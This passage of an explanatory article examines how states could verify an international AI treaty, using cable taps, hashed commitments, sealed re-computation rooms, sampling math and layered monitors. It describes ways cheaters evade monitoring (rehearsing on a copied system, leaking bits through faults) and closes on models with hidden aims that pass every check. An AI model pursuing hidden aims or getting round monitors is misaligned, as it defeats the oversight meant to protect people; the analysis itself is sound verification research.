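2. The US installs a tap on each cable. The tap hashes everything that passes, without interpreting it, and sends out only the hashes.
3. A splitter gives China a copy of what the tap sends. China recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic, to make sure that the tap is not also sending secrets.
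4. China passes the hashes through its own relay, which removes any message hidden in the timing or colour of the light. Another splitter lets the US confirm that the relay has not changed the hashes.
5. China keeps the original traffic, along with a list of the computations that it says produced it.
6. Later, the US picks some of the hashes at random. China has to bring the matching data into a sealed room inside the data centre.
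7. The room holds at least three computers. China trusts one, the US trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each checks the data against the hashes, re-runs the computation and decides whether the rules allow it.
8. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, the verdict leaves the room and the data does not.

The hashes act as commitments, and the US never sees the weights or the customers' messages.

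Re-running a large model takes fast AI chips, which are too complex for either side to trust fully. Cankaya therefore proposes having a small trusted computer send the fast chip the inputs but not the answer China claimed. Without that answer, a corrupted chip can pass only by doing the computation correctly.

The re-run must also match the original exactly, but rounding usually varies between machines. Cankaya argues that an exact match is possible if China records details such as the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the chip processed together. A demonstration worked on a model with 4 billion weights, much smaller than the models a treaty would cover.

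The number of checks depends on how much cheating the US is willing to risk missing, not on the size of the data centre. After 3,000 clean checks, the US could be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the computations broke the rules.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed room. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day using a model with 13 billion weights. If 100 of those GPUs did nothing but produce proofs, a day without a failed proof would show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. That could still be almost 5 million requests. Whether that matters depends on the rule, because a few million forbidden chats might be harmless, but a few thousand forbidden requests could be enough to plan a cyberattack.

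### What the design still assumes

The design removes the need for a common chip supplier but depends on several other things:

- Guards watch the building, its cables and everyone who enters, for as long as the agreement lasts.
- Inspectors check random samples of the splitters and other shared parts, taking some to a laboratory if necessary.
- Each state can make simple hardware that the other cannot break into.
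- The computers in the sealed room do not share a flaw.
- The owner cannot get much information past the taps, for example by radio or through the power lines.
- The owner has no large data centre that the other side does not know about.

Each state can check some of these assumptions for itself. It can send its own guards and inspectors, while the other state can insist that inspection teams include people of different backgrounds who watch each other. Other assumptions depend on unfinished engineering. Cankaya's draft leaves open how to install the taps and supply them with power securely. A separate paper on the taps, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), estimates that developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

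Stopping every leak may be impossible. For the main servers, Cankaya aims to keep hidden signals below about a thousand bits per second, too slow to be much use to someone running a forbidden model at scale. The sealed room needs stricter protection because the foreign computer inside it handles secret weights and customers' data, so leaking even a few bits could matter.

Hidden sites are a more serious gap, since taps record nothing at sites where nobody has installed them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that finding hidden chips would be the first part of enforcement to fail if dangerous AI came to need less computing power. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

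Koopmanschap and Barten also cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Some of the rest belong to known smaller companies or to owners in China, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. A state could therefore have a secret stock without causing a noticeable discrepancy in the figures, though the chips with no known owner are not necessarily being hidden.

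New chips would be easier to track, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. They would then need to search only for chips sold before the agreement began, but better training methods could make even a small hidden stock more dangerous over time.

### How soon could states do this?

Two reports from July 2025 examine a wider range of methods. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. It rates verification for AI in weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after the same effort. Weapons are harder to verify because they move around and armies will not let rivals examine them closely.

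Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four parts. The inspecting state has to verify that:

- the other state has described its computations accurately;
- those computations obey the rules;
- its known data centres are not doing anything else;
- it has no hidden data centres.

A cheater will look for the weakest part of a verification system, so excellent taps do little good if hidden data centres are easy to run. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of checking, based on chips, outside devices and people. The table combines their findings with those of Harack and colleagues.

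| Method | How soon | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | Soonest, since they need little new technology | Staff may be loyal to the cheater or lie well |
| Devices outside the chip, such as taps and power meters | Perhaps several months of focused work | A capable state could probably evade them until more research is done |
| New security features inside the chip | Several years, including time to replace old chips | Nobody can fully inspect an advanced chip without destroying it |

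MIRI's *Summary* of its own earlier research adds that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips almost immediately.

Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the technical methods, but according to both reports, success depended on research that nobody had finished. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem, because Miles Brundage helped write both.

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that states would run and guard jointly, where each state's data could be checked confidentially. Cankaya prefers a sealed room in each monitored data centre, so that confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. This would probably reassure the owner, but it creates many more rooms to guard.

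### When does cheating pay?

States do not need a system that catches every violation. They need one that makes cheating a bad bet. Cankaya borrows a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who studied opponents that will cheat only if they expect to escape notice. Let p be the chance of detection, C the cost of getting caught and G the gain from cheating. Cheating does not pay if

p × C > G.

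If the penalty for cheating is ten times the gain, any chance of detection above 10% is enough to deter it. Suppose the inspecting state makes 1,000 random checks. If the other state breaks the rules in 0.1% of its computations, the inspecting state has a 63% chance of catching it, so the penalty needs to be only about 1.6 times the gain. If the other state breaks them in 0.01%, the chance falls to 9.5% and the penalty has to be more than 10 times the gain. But cheating on a smaller scale will often gain less, which makes it easier to deter.

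The rule fails if a state thinks a secret lead in AI is worth more than any penalty its rivals could impose. Even certain detection would not deter that state, though early warning might give its rivals time to respond. The penalty also has to be believable. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls and even military attacks, all of which could hurt the states that impose them.

The sampling formula may also underestimate a cheater's chances. Cankaya acknowledges that a cheater could build a copy of the monitoring system, practise on it in secret and use only an attack that works reliably.

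### Three monitors with one flaw

Adding different kinds of monitor makes such an attack harder. If each of three monitors misses 10% of violations, and they fail independently, all three will miss only

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

As with AI auditors that share a blind spot, a common flaw would undo most of this benefit. If there is a 5% chance of a flaw that lets a cheater past all three, the chance that a violation escapes is

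5% + 95% × 0.1% ≈ 5.1%,

which is about 50 times higher. Reducing the chance of a shared flaw from 5% to 1% would lower it to 1.1%, whereas a fourth monitor with the same flaw would barely help.

The states should therefore put more effort into making the monitors different from each other than into adding more of them. Cankaya wants the monitors to use parts from separate suppliers and share as little code as possible. Simple devices help because a state can make them in its own older factories instead of buying from the few companies that make advanced chips.

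Combining technical monitors with human sources should help even more, since a flaw in a tap does not stop an engineer from reporting a secret project. But both can still fail together, because a government that controls a site closely enough to tamper with the taps may also be able to frighten its staff into silence.

### A fault or a violation?

A failed check does not prove that anyone cheated, because a cosmic ray can flip a bit in a computer's memory and software can misclassify an unusual case. If one check in a million fails by accident, and the states make 10,000 checks a day at each of 100 data centres, they will get about one false alarm a day.

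If the states treated every alarm as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse. Cankaya cites the mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as an example of the danger of acting on ambiguous technical evidence. But if the states dismissed alarms too easily, a cheater could blame a malfunction. If a violation has a 60% chance of setting off an alarm, but the cheater can explain away three alarms in four, the chance of a penalty is only 15%. To deter cheating, the penalty then has to be almost 7 times the gain instead of 1.7 times.

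The inspecting state could exploit faults too. It could program its computer in the sealed room to give a different result from the others as a signal, leaking one bit of secret information each time. Cankaya proposes that the states agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate before they investigate.

They would also need to test the system beforehand to learn how often it fails by accident, and agree on what happens after an alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting state could escalate gradually, first asking for an explanation, then investigating further, demanding more intrusive checks, calling for the data centre to pause, and finally imposing partial penalties.

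Even a proven violation may leave doubt about who was responsible, because a company might have broken the rules without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues propose requiring governments to report violations on their territory. A government that stayed silent about a violation it should have noticed would then come under suspicion.

### Obeying the rules with an unsafe model

All of these methods verify what computers did. If the treaty included a list of approved models, the sealed room could show that China had run only models on the list, but not that those models deserved to be there. Baker and colleagues say that even reliably verifying that a model scored below some limit on a risk test does not establish whether the limit addresses the danger. In its summary, MIRI judges that, as of 2026, AI systems' abilities are advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

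Both states could therefore obey the treaty while running models with hidden aims that neither government wanted. Better monitoring of the data centres would not reveal those aims, because the models would be doing permitted work on permitted chips.

If researchers found a better way to detect hidden aims, the states could apply it to models they had approved years earlier, provided the owners had kept the data. Cankaya's example rules would require states to commit to each saved version of a model during training, and the computers in the sealed room could run new inspection software on old evidence.
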